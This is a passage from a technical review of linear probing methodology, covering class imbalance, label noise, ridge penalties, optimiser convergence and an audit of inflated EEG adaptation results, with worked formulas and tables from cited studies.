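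Class weights are less dependable when the training set is linearly separable, as it often is with thousands of dimensions. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that they do not change the boundary an unpenalized linear classifier eventually reaches. Once the classes are separated, training can keep lowering the loss by making all the probe's weights larger. The few examples nearest the boundary eventually dominate the loss, and multiplying their losses by a class weight does not change the final boundary. But the classifier approaches that boundary very slowly, at a rate of 1/log t after t steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that on separable synthetic data, the boundary of a logistic regression still depended on the class weights after 10,000 passes through the data. The effect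 of class weights on an unpenalized probe therefore depends on when training stops. With a ridge penalty, they affect the final boundary too, because the penalty keeps the probe's weights from growing forever.

For separable data, Lyu and colleagues recommend instead requiring minority examples to lie τ times as far from the boundary as majority examples. They prove that changing τ moves the threshold without changing the direction. Choosing a threshold on held-out data would have the same effect. If the question is only whether a signal exists, AUC avoids the problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

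### How much are extra negatives worth?

No threshold can repair a direction estimated from too few examples. In the two-cloud model, the error in each dimension of the estimated direction has variance

(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)/4

A balanced set of n emails gives 1/n, so n₁ spam and n₀ ordinary emails are equivalent to a balanced set of 4n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) emails. With five spam emails, the equivalent size is 10 for five ordinary emails and 19.9 for 1,750, and it approaches 20 as more ordinary emails are added. Adding ordinary emails alone to a balanced set therefore helps no more than doubling both classes.

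By the same formula, a large dataset with very unequal classes may contain little information. A thousand emails are equivalent to 360 balanced ones if 10 percent are spam, and to only 40 if 1 percent are. An experimenter with a fixed labelling budget should therefore look for more positive examples.

Researchers sometimes discard negatives until the classes are equal in size. With 100 spam and 900 ordinary emails, this cuts the effective sample size by nearly half, from 360 to 200. The loss matters most when the learning curve is still steep. Discarding negatives can make sense when computing their activations takes a lot of compute, or when most of them are near-duplicates, but class weights or a better threshold can correct for the imbalance without losing data. *Partial Resampling of Imbalanced Data* (2022) found that, for other classifiers, making the classes more equal improved results,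 but making them completely equal rarely gave the best ones.

Logistic regression behaves in a similar way. The statistician Art Owen analysed what happens when the majority class grows without limit and the minority class stays fixed, and *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) builds on his analysis. The constant b goes to minus infinity, but the other weights stay finite if the classes overlap enough, as *On the Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* (2017) explains. The minority examples affect these weights only through their average, so in a dataset with a billion ordinary emails, five spam emails give nearly the same weights as five copies of their average would. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, found that the variance of the remaining random error also depends only on that average.

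If the majority cloud is Gaussian and equally noisy in every direction, the limiting weights are exactly the difference between the two class averages, as in the two-cloud probe. If some directions are noisier than others, logistic regression gives the noisier ones less weight. Extra negatives then help show which directions are noisy, a benefit the simple formula leaves out, so they could be worth more than a doubling. The theory is only a rough guide for real probes, because a few thousand negatives in a few thousand dimensions usually don't satisfy the overlap condition.

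### Testing the limit with one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negatives improve a probe. On Enron-Spam, they compared probes trained on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails with probes trained on the same spam and 1,750 ordinary emails. They ran a second comparison with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a language model to say things it does not believe, using up to 340 honest answers as negatives. They weighted the loss for their linear probes and tested on balanced sets. They also tested the email probes on spam text messages, which they had not used in training.

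The table shows the average change from adding the extra negatives, for the five probe types with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe detects at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| Test data and measure | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam, AUC | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Enron-Spam, recall | +0.093 | +0.015 |
| MASK, AUC | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| MASK, recall | +0.034 | +0.041 |
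| Text messages, AUC | +0.012 | −0.011 |
| Text messages, recall | −0.031 | −0.059 |

The AUC gains on the first two datasets look much like the effect of doubling the effective data. With |μ| = 1.5 and noise equivalent to 220 dimensions, the two-cloud model predicts that 1,750 negatives raise the AUC by 0.068 with 5 positives and by 0.012 with 100. At 100 positives, the extra negatives still nearly double the effective data, from 200 to 378, but the learning curve is almost flat by then. This is a loose test because |μ| and the number of dimensions are guesses. Still, it shows that the measured gains are compatible with the limit, and that a gain near zero at 50 to 150 positives does not mean the extra negatives contain no information.

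The results on text messages suggest that the formula is unreliable when the test data differ from the training data. This is probably because the extra negatives were all Enron emails. They taught the probe to distinguish spam from Enron's mail more precisely, which may not help it much in recognizing an ordinary text message. More negatives also lowered the AUC of attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

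Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to make up for missing positives by having GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on one to ten real examples. For the five best types of probe, doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Ten or twenty times as many positives gave worse results than a modest increase, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. The researchers read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to one another.

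The two-cloud model explains why such emails are of limited use. If 19 generated emails share the peculiarities of one real email, averaging the 20 does not remove those peculiarities. The generated emails may also share a style that real spam lacks, which a probe can mistake for the signal. Probes that compare an activation with the average activation of each class got much worse as the share of generated spam grew, while probes on sparse autoencoder latents were still improving at twenty times the original amount of spam. Even varied generated data may not be enough. Checkervarty used four generators and still found a gap between probes trained on generated conversations and probes trained on the evaluation distributions, which he attributes to the generated data.

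### Cell types with three training examples

In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) studied three networks that read the gene activity of single cells. They fine-tuned (further trained) each network to name a cell's type, and tried six loss functions, most of them designed to help with rare classes. In data from patients with multiple sclerosis, the fine-tuned classifiers largely failed to recognize phagocytes and a cluster called oligodendrocyte C, because each had only three training cells.

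Dong and Zhong then froze the networks and fitted logistic regression probes with class weights to their final activations. They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of a probe's positive calls that are right). The probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 for oligodendrocyte C, and between 0.25 and 0.46 for phagocytes. In all six combinations of network and cell type, the probe beat the best of the six fine-tuned classifiers. On a network called scGPT, for example, the probe scored 0.465 for oligodendrocyte C and the best classifier scored 0.329. The probes had high recall but low precision.

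The probes had two advantages over the fine-tuned classifiers in this comparison, because Dong and Zhong cross-validated the probes within the test set's activations. The test set contains 34 oligodendrocyte C cells and 82 phagocytes, so with five-fold cross-validation, each probe trained on about 27 oligodendrocyte C cells or 66 phagocytes. The fine-tuned classifiers had three cells of the rare type. The probes also trained and tested on cells from the same group of patients, whereas the classifiers had to generalize to patients who were absent from their training data.

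Dong and Zhong conclude that the loss functions are part of the reason the signal went unused. The experiment cannot establish this, since the extra rare cells might account for the whole difference. It does show that the activations contained some signal for both cell types, and that a near-zero score from a classifier with three positives was poor evidence that the signal was absent. The probes had much less of an advantage on microglia, a rare type that the fine-tuned classifiers could learn with a suitable loss. For microglia, the probe beat the best classifier by 4.3 points on one network and lost by 1.6 and 8.5 points on the other two.

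Dong and Zhong found that, across 19 rare cell types, changing the loss helped more when there were fewer training cells (the benefit's correlation with the logarithm of their number was −0.77), but the benefit did not depend on the type's share of the dataset. This fits the two-cloud model, where the push that misplaces the threshold is d/(2n₁) and n₁ is the number of minority examples. But they took the best of six losses for each cell type, which inflates the benefit most for the types with the noisiest scores, probably the smallest ones.

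### Random errors in the labels

Suppose that half the test emails are spam, and that someone flips each label with probability r, regardless of the email's content. A probe has a true AUC of A. To find the AUC that the experimenter will measure, pick one email labelled spam and one labelled ordinary. There are four possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − r)². The probe ranks the pair correctly with probability A.
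- Both labels are wrong, with probability r². The ranking agrees with the labels with probability 1 − A.
- Both emails are really spam, with probability r(1 − r). The ranking agrees with the labels half the time.
- Both emails are really ordinary, also with probability r(1 − r), and again the ranking agrees half the time.

Adding these up gives

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2r)(A − 0.5)

If 20 percent of the test labels are flipped (r = 0.2), a true AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.74, and even a perfect probe scores only 0.80. In balanced classes, wrong test labels alone seldom reduce a strong signal to chance, since 46 percent of them would have to be flipped to lower the AUC from 0.90 to 0.53.

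Unequal classes make wrong test labels much more harmful. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes a framework in which each noisy class is a mixture of the two true classes. If a share α of the emails labelled spam are really ordinary, and a share β of those labelled ordinary are really spam, 1 − 2r becomes 1 − α − β by the same argument. If 1 percent of emails are spam and 10 percent of all labels are flipped at random, most of the emails labelled spam are ordinary ones with a flipped label, so α is 0.92. A probe with a true AUC of 0.90 then has a measured AUC of 0.53. Anyone probing for a rare behaviour should therefore check the positive labels first, by hand if possible.

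Random flips in the training labels do a different kind of damage. In balanced classes, the emails labelled spam now centre on (1 − r)μ − rμ = (1 − 2r)μ, so the signal in the estimated direction shrinks while the noise stays almost the same. Putting this into the accuracy formula gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( |μ|² / √(|μ|² + d/(n(1 − 2r)²)) )

The probe behaves as if it had n(1 − 2r)² correct labels, so it needs 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels to make up for the flips. The flips don't change the ceiling. The table shows the effect on a probe with 1,000 training labels, |μ| = 1.5 and 4,096 equally noisy dimensions.

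| Share of labels flipped | Training data needed to compensate | AUC on correct test labels | AUC on test labels flipped at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 1.2 × | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 1.6 × | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 2.8 × | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 6.3 × | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 25 × | 0.62 | 0.52 |

When 40 percent of the labels are wrong, a signal that would have given an AUC of 0.90 gives only 0.52, barely above chance. Correcting only the test labels would raise the AUC to 0.62. Collecting more training data with the same error rate would eventually help, but the measured AUC could not exceed 0.60 until the test labels were corrected.

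Validation labels are used only to choose among settings, such as penalty strengths. Random flips shrink the expected difference in AUC between any two settings but do not reverse it. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) concludes more generally that one can optimize AUC and balanced error without knowing the error rates. Noisy validation labels are therefore still useful, although if a fraction r of them are flipped, choosing equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many. When Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels in their datasets, they did not trust the corrupted validation labels to choose between types of probe, so they compared two fixed types. That was reasonable at high error rates but probably overcautious at 5 or 10 percent.

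### What experiments with flipped labels found

The two-cloud formula is close to a best case, because a difference-of-means probe, unlike logistic regression, cannot adjust its boundary to fit individual wrong labels. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured the harm from wrong labels on three image networks. They replaced 20 or 40 percent of the training labels with a random wrong class, kept the test labels correct, and trained linear probes to sort small photographs into ten classes.

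With correct labels and a default ridge penalty, probes trained on 5,000 images were between 81 and 89 percent accurate. With 4,000 images and 40 percent of the labels wrong, the default probes were only 50 to 61 percent accurate. When Wang and Zhang instead chose the penalty using 1,000 correctly labelled validation images, accuracy recovered to between 76 and 86 percent. The default probe on EfficientNet-B0 fell the most, from 89 to 50 percent, and the tuned one reached 86 percent.

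A version of the two-cloud argument for ten equal classes implies that errors at this rate multiply the data requirement by about 3.2, so 4,000 noisy labels are about as useful as 1,200 correct ones. The tuned probes scored only three to five points lower than they did with the 5,000 correct labels, which seems plausible for that reduction in effective data. Most of the default probes' loss came from fitting the wrong labels too closely.

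Wang and Zhang also found that the 40 directions in which the activations vary most contained at least 98.5 percent of the measured differences between class averages. The hundreds of remaining directions added little signal but let the probe memorize wrong labels. On EfficientNet-B0 with 40 percent of labels wrong, a default probe was 85 percent accurate when restricted to about 60 leading directions, but 49 percent accurate when it used all 1,280. These results come from image networks and artificial label errors, and the recovery in accuracy depended on having correct validation labels.

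There is less evidence on language models. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, flipped 5, 10 and 15 percent of the labels of linear probes for 27 simple concepts, such as the difference between an English word and its French translation. They used these probes to judge sparse autoencoders, so they measured the correlation between each probe's output and the best-matching latent. It fell slightly as they flipped more labels. Under the formula, flipping 15 percent of labels roughly doubles the data requirement. The slight fall is compatible with that, but the experiment did not measure the noisy probes' accuracy. They also simulated unequal classes by changing the class weights, which mainly moves the threshold and does not reproduce the more serious problem, the shortage of minority examples.

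Real datasets can have many wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to check 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and the majority vote contradicted 25 percent of the labels. If these were random errors in balanced classes, a probe would need four times as much data as it would with correct labels, and a perfect probe would score 0.75 against these labels. The language models presumably made mistakes too, so the true error rate is probably lower. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with the labels 13 percent of the time.

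### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors average out as the data grow, but systematic ones may not. If an annotator marks every email that contains the word "free" as spam, the probe will learn to detect that word, and more labels from the same annotator will make it better at detecting it. The probe then scores well on that annotator's test labels for the wrong reason, and it can score poorly on a more careful annotator's labels even though the activations contain an excellent signal for real spam.

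Some uneven errors are less harmful than this. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan studied error rates that vary from example to example. They proved that if the rate does not also depend on the true class, any method that learns to classify optimally under the noisy labels also does so under the correct ones. The intuition is that if fewer than half the labels are wrong within each kind of email, the most common label for each kind is still correct. This guarantee often does not apply to a linear probe, because it covers methods that eventually find the best possible classifier of any form. A linear probe is limited to a weighted sum, so it has to compromise between kinds of email, and uneven errors can change the compromise.

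Checking labels with several judges helps if the judges do not make the same mistakes. For the harmful-reply and instruction-following evaluation sets, Checkervarty required two language models to agree with the intended label and verified 30 to 40 percent of the examples by hand. Three of the four harmful-reply sets paired a harmful answer with a harmless answer to the same prompt, so a probe that had only learned to recognize dangerous topics would score at chance on them.

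A label can also be correct about the world but wrong about the network. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model believes a statement, but labels each statement by whether it is true. If the model is mistaken about 20 percent of true statements and 20 percent of false ones, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will have an AUC of only 0.80 against these labels. Training on them is worse than training on labels flipped at random, because a model's mistakes tend to cluster around common misconceptions and obscure subjects, and the probe can learn that pattern.

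Tyagi and Heimersheim tried to remove these cases by asking Gemma-2-9b whether each email was spam and keeping only the emails for which it preferred the right answer. MASK allows a similar check, because the model first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and is only then pressed to agree with a boss who has the date wrong. Tyagi and Heimersheim used only the questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure. They note that their email filter was lenient, since it kept emails on which the model was almost undecided. But after filtering, the model's belief matches the truth for every remaining email, so a probe trained on these emails could be detecting either one.

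## Can the penalty or the optimiser make a probe fail?

A bad choice of penalty or optimiser can make a probe score near chance even when there is a signal to find and the probe has plenty of correct labels in balanced classes. The penalty changes which set of weights counts as best, and the optimiser is the algorithm that searches for that set.

### Why the weights can grow forever

Once the weights and the constant b separate the training classes, scaling them up together always lowers the loss. An email that scores 1 in the right direction adds 0.31 to the loss. If the weights and b double, it scores 2 and adds 0.13. At scores of 4 and 8, it adds 0.018 and 0.0003. Unpenalized logistic regression therefore has no finite solution on linearly separable data.

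A finite solution exists only if the classes overlap. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when to expect overlap for Gaussian activations. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the activations, the classes almost always overlap when d/n is below one half, which agrees with Cover's result. The threshold falls as the signal gets stronger or the classes become less equal. For a 90/10 split with no signal it is 0.255, so a probe with 4,096 dimensions needs about 16,000 examples instead of the 8,192 needed with balanced classes. Correlations between dimensions don't change the threshold. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to the wider family of elliptical distributions.

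Most probing datasets are well below these sizes. Gao and colleagues tested 168 combinations of layer and dataset, and a linear classifier separated the training set without error in 152 of them. Some of their runs did not converge, so the true number may be higher. Candès and Sur used a linear programme to determine whether any given dataset is linearly separable.

The software still returns finite weights because it eventually stops. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, starts from zero weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On separable data, the weights keep growing as their direction approaches that of the widest-gap classifier that Lyu and colleagues analysed.

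The growth in length ruins the probabilities but does not affect AUC, which depends only on the direction. A test email with a score of 20 toward the wrong class adds 20 to the loss, while a guess of 50 percent adds 0.69. An experimenter who judges probes by cross-entropy may therefore find one "worse than chance" even though it ranks emails well. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the expected loss on new data goes to infinity if training never stops. If training stops at the right time, the expected loss approaches the best possible value as the amount of training data grows.

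The final direction can also be poor. In their simulation, with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the error rate on new data rose once the probe began to fit every training label. They also proved that, for a broad class of noisy problems, a classifier that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best error rate, while one whose training is stopped early needs only polynomially many. The ideal stopping time in these proofs depends on the true weights, so in practice the experimenter has to use validation data to choose when to stop.

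### What a ridge penalty changes

With a ridge penalty, the probe minimizes

J + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

where J is the average loss and b goes unpenalized. Doubling the weights now quadruples the penalty, so beyond some length the cost exceeds the gain and the solution is finite.

The penalty also changes the probe's direction. On separable data, a very small λ gives nearly the widest-gap classifier, which depends on the few training examples closest to the boundary and so fits their noise. In Wang and Zhang's experiment with 40 percent wrong labels, this kind of overfitting lowered one image probe's accuracy by 36 points. A very large λ shrinks all the weights towards zero, but when the classes are balanced, their direction approaches the difference between the class averages, which is the direction a difference-of-means probe uses. Intermediate values of λ give directions between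 these two.

An enormous penalty pushes a probe towards the difference of means. In the round clouds of the two-cloud model, that is the ideal direction, so the AUC stays intact. A strong penalty does damage the probe when dimensions share noise. Suppose dimension 1 averages +0.2 for spam and −0.2 for ordinary mail, with a noise variance of 1. Dimension 2 has the same average for both classes, but its noise has a correlation of 0.98 with the noise in dimension 1. Subtracting 0.98 times dimension 2 from dimension 1 cancels nearly all the noise. A probe that does this is 84 percent accurate, with an AUC of 0.92. The difference of means gives dimension 2 a weight of zero, because its class averages are equal. That probe is 58 percent accurate, with an AUC of 0.61, and more labels cannot improve it. In *Penalization-induced shrinking without rotation in high dimensional GLM regression*, Massa,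 Jonker and Coolen (2022) call this effect an unwanted rotation and propose a more general penalty that avoids it.

Stopping the optimiser too soon has a similar effect. If the classes are balanced, the first step of gradient descent from zero weights also points along the difference of means, and later steps correct for shared noise. Wu and colleagues compared weights from early stopping with weights from a matching ridge penalty. The two always point within 45 degrees of each other, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. These bounds are loose, but they explain why an undertrained probe tends to behave like an overpenalised one.

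### One number, several meanings

Papers often report a penalty as a single number, whose meaning depends on the software.

| Setting | What the software does | Equivalent λ in the formula above |
|---|---|---|
| λ on the average loss | Minimizes average loss + (λ/2)\|w\|² | λ |
| λ on the summed loss | Minimizes summed loss + (λ/2)\|w\|² | λ/n |
| C, as in scikit-learn | Minimizes C × summed loss + ½\|w\|² | 1/(nC) |
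| Weight decay in AdamW | Shrinks the weights slightly at every step | None that holds in general |

With 1,000 examples, a λ of 1 gives a penalty a thousand times stronger when applied with the average loss than with the summed loss. Unlike λ, a larger C means a weaker penalty. If C stays fixed along a learning curve, the penalty also weakens relative to the average loss as the number of examples grows.

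Weight decay is the easiest penalty to misread, because a probe trained with a reported weight decay of 0.01 may in effect have had no penalty. AdamW, a common optimiser for neural networks, shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, that fraction is one in a million, so 1,000 steps shrink the weights by only 0.1 percent.

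### A tuned penalty against a fixed one

Gao and colleagues measured how much a poor penalty harms probes of language models. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six yes-or-no datasets. For every layer, they recorded the activation at the last token, standardized it and trained a logistic regression probe. Their method, RAPTOR, tries 100 penalties, with C from 0.0001 to 100, and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. It then refits the probe on the training and validation data together. The comparison probe went through the same steps with C fixed at 1, scikit-learn's default. They also tested a difference-of-means probe.

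The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all layers, the six models and five random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Difference of means | Fixed penalty | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 81.6 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Statements about cities (true or false) | 88.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| Common claims (true or false) | 66.0 | 64.7 | 70.6 |
| CounterFact (true or false) | 66.9 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
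| HateXplain (hate speech) | 64.9 | 68.2 | 73.7 |
| Headlines (sarcastic or sincere) | 80.4 | 86.6 | 88.5 |

Tuning the penalty gained 3.5 points on average, and 3.1 points at the layer with the best validation score. It helped most on the three datasets where probes did worst. For Llama-3.1-8B on HateXplain, the tuned probe averaged 75.0 percent and the fixed one 67.6. The fixed penalty is towards the weak end of the range, so its lower scores are probably due mostly to overfitting. The difference of means is roughly what an extreme penalty would give, although Gao and colleagues computed it on unstandardized activations. It averaged 7.2 points below the tuned probe but beat the fixed penalty on the common claims.

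None of these losses would have turned a clear signal into a null result, but they could have reversed a comparison between networks. With the fixed default penalty, accuracy on HateXplain falls as the Qwen models get larger, from 68.7 percent at 3 billion parameters to 67.7 at 7 billion and 66.3 at 32 billion. With tuned penalties, it rises from 70.9 to 73.0 and 74.0. A researcher who relied on the default would have concluded that larger models represent hate speech less clearly.

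The more complex nonlinear probe xRFM averaged 81.88 percent, practically the same as the tuned linear probe's 81.85, but took longer to train.

Tuning also made the learned direction more repeatable. Gao and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the data 20 times, retrained the probe each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the directions, where 1 means identical. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 for tuned probes and 0.81 for fixed ones. Any two of these runs share about 80 percent of their examples, so directions learned from entirely separate data would be less similar. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the difference of means had the highest median similarity, 0.99, and the lowest average accuracy.

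### Signal and noise in the learned direction

To explain these results, Gao and colleagues adapt a theorem from Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. In this model, the activations are Gaussian and equally noisy in every direction, and one true direction determines how likely each activation is to have a positive label. The learned weights have a signal part of length α along the true direction and a noise part of length σ perpendicular to it. When n and d are both large, α and σ depend only on the ratio n/d, the penalty and the signal strength.

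The accuracy formula follows from these two lengths. Let Z be a new activation's position along the true direction, in standard deviations. Its label is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−κZ)), where κ is the strength of the signal. The probe's score is αZ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, so the score is positive with probability Φ(αZ/σ). The probe is right when the label and the score have the same sign, and its accuracy is the probability of this averaged over Z.

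This formula depends on the weights only through the ratio α/σ. With κ = 2, even a perfect direction gives only 78 percent accuracy, because the labels are partly random. Accuracy drops to 68 percent when the signal and noise parts of the weights are equally long, and to 55 percent when the noise part is five times as long as the signal part. A penalty helps if it shrinks the noise part by a larger proportion than the signal part, and the best λ can lie in the middle of the range.

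Real activations violate the model's assumptions, since their dimensions are correlated, unequal in variance and not Gaussian. Gao and colleagues therefore claim only that the model explains the general pattern. They tested this by training probes on six different amounts of data in 12 settings and comparing the actual accuracy with a prediction based on the formula. The median correlation was 0.90, but this is weak support because they reported the penalty that gave the best rank correlation in each setting. The prediction also used the trained probe's own scores, so nobody could have used it to decide in advance how many labels to collect. Finally, they kept d fixed within each setting, so the test cannot distinguish an effect of n/d from an effect of n alone.

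### A gain of 36 points that disappeared

The clearest case of faulty fitting involves BIOT and CBraMod, two neural networks pretrained on large collections of EEG (recordings of electrical activity from the scalp). In 2026, Dani and Liebe proposed adapting the last block of such a network to a new dataset, without using labels, before training a linear probe on the network. They reported that on CHB-MIT, a public dataset for detecting epileptic seizures, this raised AUC from 0.469 to 0.831 for BIOT and from 0.541 to 0.837 for CBraMod. These results seemed to show that the unadapted networks held almost no linearly readable information about seizures.

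In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) audited the released code, wrote an independent version that gave matching results, and found three separate problems.

Because of a loading fault, the code for the adapted network loaded the pretrained weights only if the user filled in a setting that none of the released files filled in. By default, it therefore adapted a network with random weights and compared it with the pretrained one. On the two patients in the test set, random BIOT features scored 0.901 and pretrained features scored 0.550. When Johny and Sankoorikal loaded the pretrained weights in both cases, adaptation changed BIOT's AUC by −0.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.8 to +2.6. The random network's advantage was specific to those two patients, and it shrank from about 36 points to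 0.2 when Johny and Sankoorikal averaged over five different groups of test patients.

This fault says nothing about probes as such, because the probe was reading a different network from the one the experimenters had in mind.

For CBraMod, the code mistakenly attached the probe to the output of a final layer used only to reconstruct the EEG signal during pretraining, instead of to the encoder's output. It also left on dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the network's internal values and is meant only for training. Johny and Sankoorikal tested each combination of probe position and dropout setting on the frozen network.

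| Probe reads | AUC, dropout off | AUC, dropout on |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 0.920 | 0.871 |
| Reconstruction layer | 0.833 | 0.654 |

The two mistakes lowered the score by 9 and 5 points separately, but by 27 together. The reconstruction layer nearly removes directions that carry about two thirds of the variance in the encoder's output, and dropout then shifts what remains by 2.8 times its normal spread between recordings. With the probe repaired, the frozen network scored 0.920, compared with 0.541 in the original paper, and adaptation added 0.01 points. The known mistakes lower the score only to about 0.65, which leaves 10 or 11 points of the original shortfall unexplained.

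Johny and Sankoorikal fixed the other two problems, but their probes were still undertrained. Their standard recipe trained each probe for 10 passes through the data at a single learning rate. They then tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with up to 500 passes, and stopped when the validation AUC no longer improved. On Siena, a second dataset of 14 patients, the AUC of the frozen BIOT network rose from 0.513, which most researchers would have called a null result, to 0.736 with identical activations.

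Undertraining also contributed to BIOT's low baseline on the original CHB-MIT split. The same frozen network scored 0.550 with the short recipe and 0.840 with a logistic regression on standardized activations.

An undertrained probe can create a false difference between two networks if it is easier to train on one of them. With the short recipe, adaptation appeared to improve BIOT on Siena by 9.2 points, but the gain was 1.7 points with thorough training for both networks. The gains from two heavier forms of adaptation fell from about 21 points to 2.4 and 3.1.

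Johny and Sankoorikal made 18 such comparisons with thoroughly trained probes. In 12 of them, an equivalence test showed that the effect of adaptation was smaller than 3 points in either direction, and the other six were unresolved.

| Network and data | Activations | Effect of adaptation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, CHB-MIT, original split | Standardized | −0.5 | −8.9 to +7.9 |
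| BIOT, same split, input scaled as in pretraining | Standardized | +5.7 | −1.0 to +12.3 |
| BIOT, Siena | Raw | +1.7 | −1.0 to +4.4 |
| BIOT, Siena | Standardized | +1.7 | −0.7 to +4.1 |
| BIOT, Siena with filtered signals | Standardized | +1.3 | −6.0 to +8.7 |
| CBraMod, CHB-MIT, five patient groups | Raw | +0.3 | −11.1 to +11.8 |

Adaptation might therefore still help BIOT by several points in some settings. Johny and Sankoorikal also could not determine which configuration produced the published numbers, because none they tried reproduced the original results as a whole. They chose the repaired probe after seeing earlier results, though it reads the encoder output, as the official CBraMod code for the same dataset does.

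### Checking the fit

The audit suggests three checks that any probing experiment could include. The first is whether the optimiser finished. With the short recipe, the best validation score came at the last pass in 58 of 90 BIOT fits, a clear sign that training had stopped too soon. Penalized logistic regression allows a stricter test, because its loss has a single minimum and the gradient there is zero. Johny and Sankoorikal fitted 840 such probes, and all of them met the requirement that every entry of the gradient be below 0.00001. This test has to use the gradient of the average loss, because with n training examples the gradient of the summed loss is n times larger and can make a finished fit look unfinished. They also refitted the 120 selected probes with a stricter stopping rule, and every validation AUC changed by less than 0.1 points. Gao and colleagues had a minor lapse of this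 kind, with 16 of their fixed-penalty fits at one layer of Gemma reaching the iteration limit.

The second check is whether the selected settings lie at the edge of the search grid. If the strongest penalty or the largest learning rate in the grid gives the best validation score, a better value may lie beyond it. In the audit's 30-setting search, 864 of 1,010 selected probes were at an edge. Many of these are probably harmless, because one edge is a weight decay of zero, which cannot go any lower, and ties went to the smaller value. The 428 probes with the largest learning rate are more worrying, because a still larger one might have done better. Among the penalized logistic regressions, which all converged, 45 of 120 selected probes were at an edge, and 39 of these had the strongest penalty available. A fit can converge and still fail this second check, because convergence only shows that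 the optimiser found the best weights for a given penalty.

The third check applies to comparisons. Every network, layer or condition should get the same search, with the same grid, the same maximum number of passes and the same validation rule. Using the same *settings* is not enough. For example, random BIOT features vary 3.5 to 11 times as much as pretrained ones, so a single learning rate trains the two probes at very different speeds. A longer search for one condition is also unfair, because it has more chances to find a good setting and to get lucky on the validation set.

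### Choosing a penalty with a handful of positives

All of this assumes enough validation data. With five positive validation examples, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.13, even with unlimited negatives. Two penalties tested on the same examples share some of this error, but the one with the higher AUC may still score better by chance.

Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, uses every positive but can still choose a poor penalty. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) describes two datasets of 100 records, with a single yes-or-no predictor, that differ only in the outcome of one record. Leave-one-out cross-validation picked the weakest penalty on the grid for one dataset and the strongest for the other, a difference of eight orders of magnitude. In larger simulations, with 100 to 500 records and 10 or 25 percent positives,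 the tuned penalties varied widely and were negatively correlated with the best ones. Penalties fixed in advance gave more accurate weights and predictions.

The simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues had at most 15 predictors, so their penalty values don't apply to probes, but their reasoning does. A ridge penalty of λ on the summed loss is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/λ. They used λ = 2, which is sensible for a few standardized predictors. With 4,096 standardized dimensions, the same assumption implies a typical score of √(4,096/2), or about 45, which means near-certainty about almost every email. For a typical score of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95 percent, λ would need to be 4,096/3², or about 455. In scikit-learn that is a C of about 0.002, far below the default of 1. This value is a starting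 point and still needs testing on real probes.

Šinkovec and colleagues also had good results with Firth's correction, a penalty with no strength to tune. The correction depends on the determinant of a matrix that is singular when there are more dimensions than examples, so it does not work for a typical probe.

The experimenter can also choose the penalty using another concept that has plenty of labels. This means taking activations from the same layer, cutting the training set to five positives, for example, and finding the penalty that does best on the thousands of remaining labels. Repeating this with several concepts shows whether the best penalty is similar enough across them to reuse. If it is not, the experimenter can fix three or four widely spaced penalties in advance and report the test score for each, since reporting only the highest would inflate the result.

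## How do outlier and unscaled dimensions mislead a probe?

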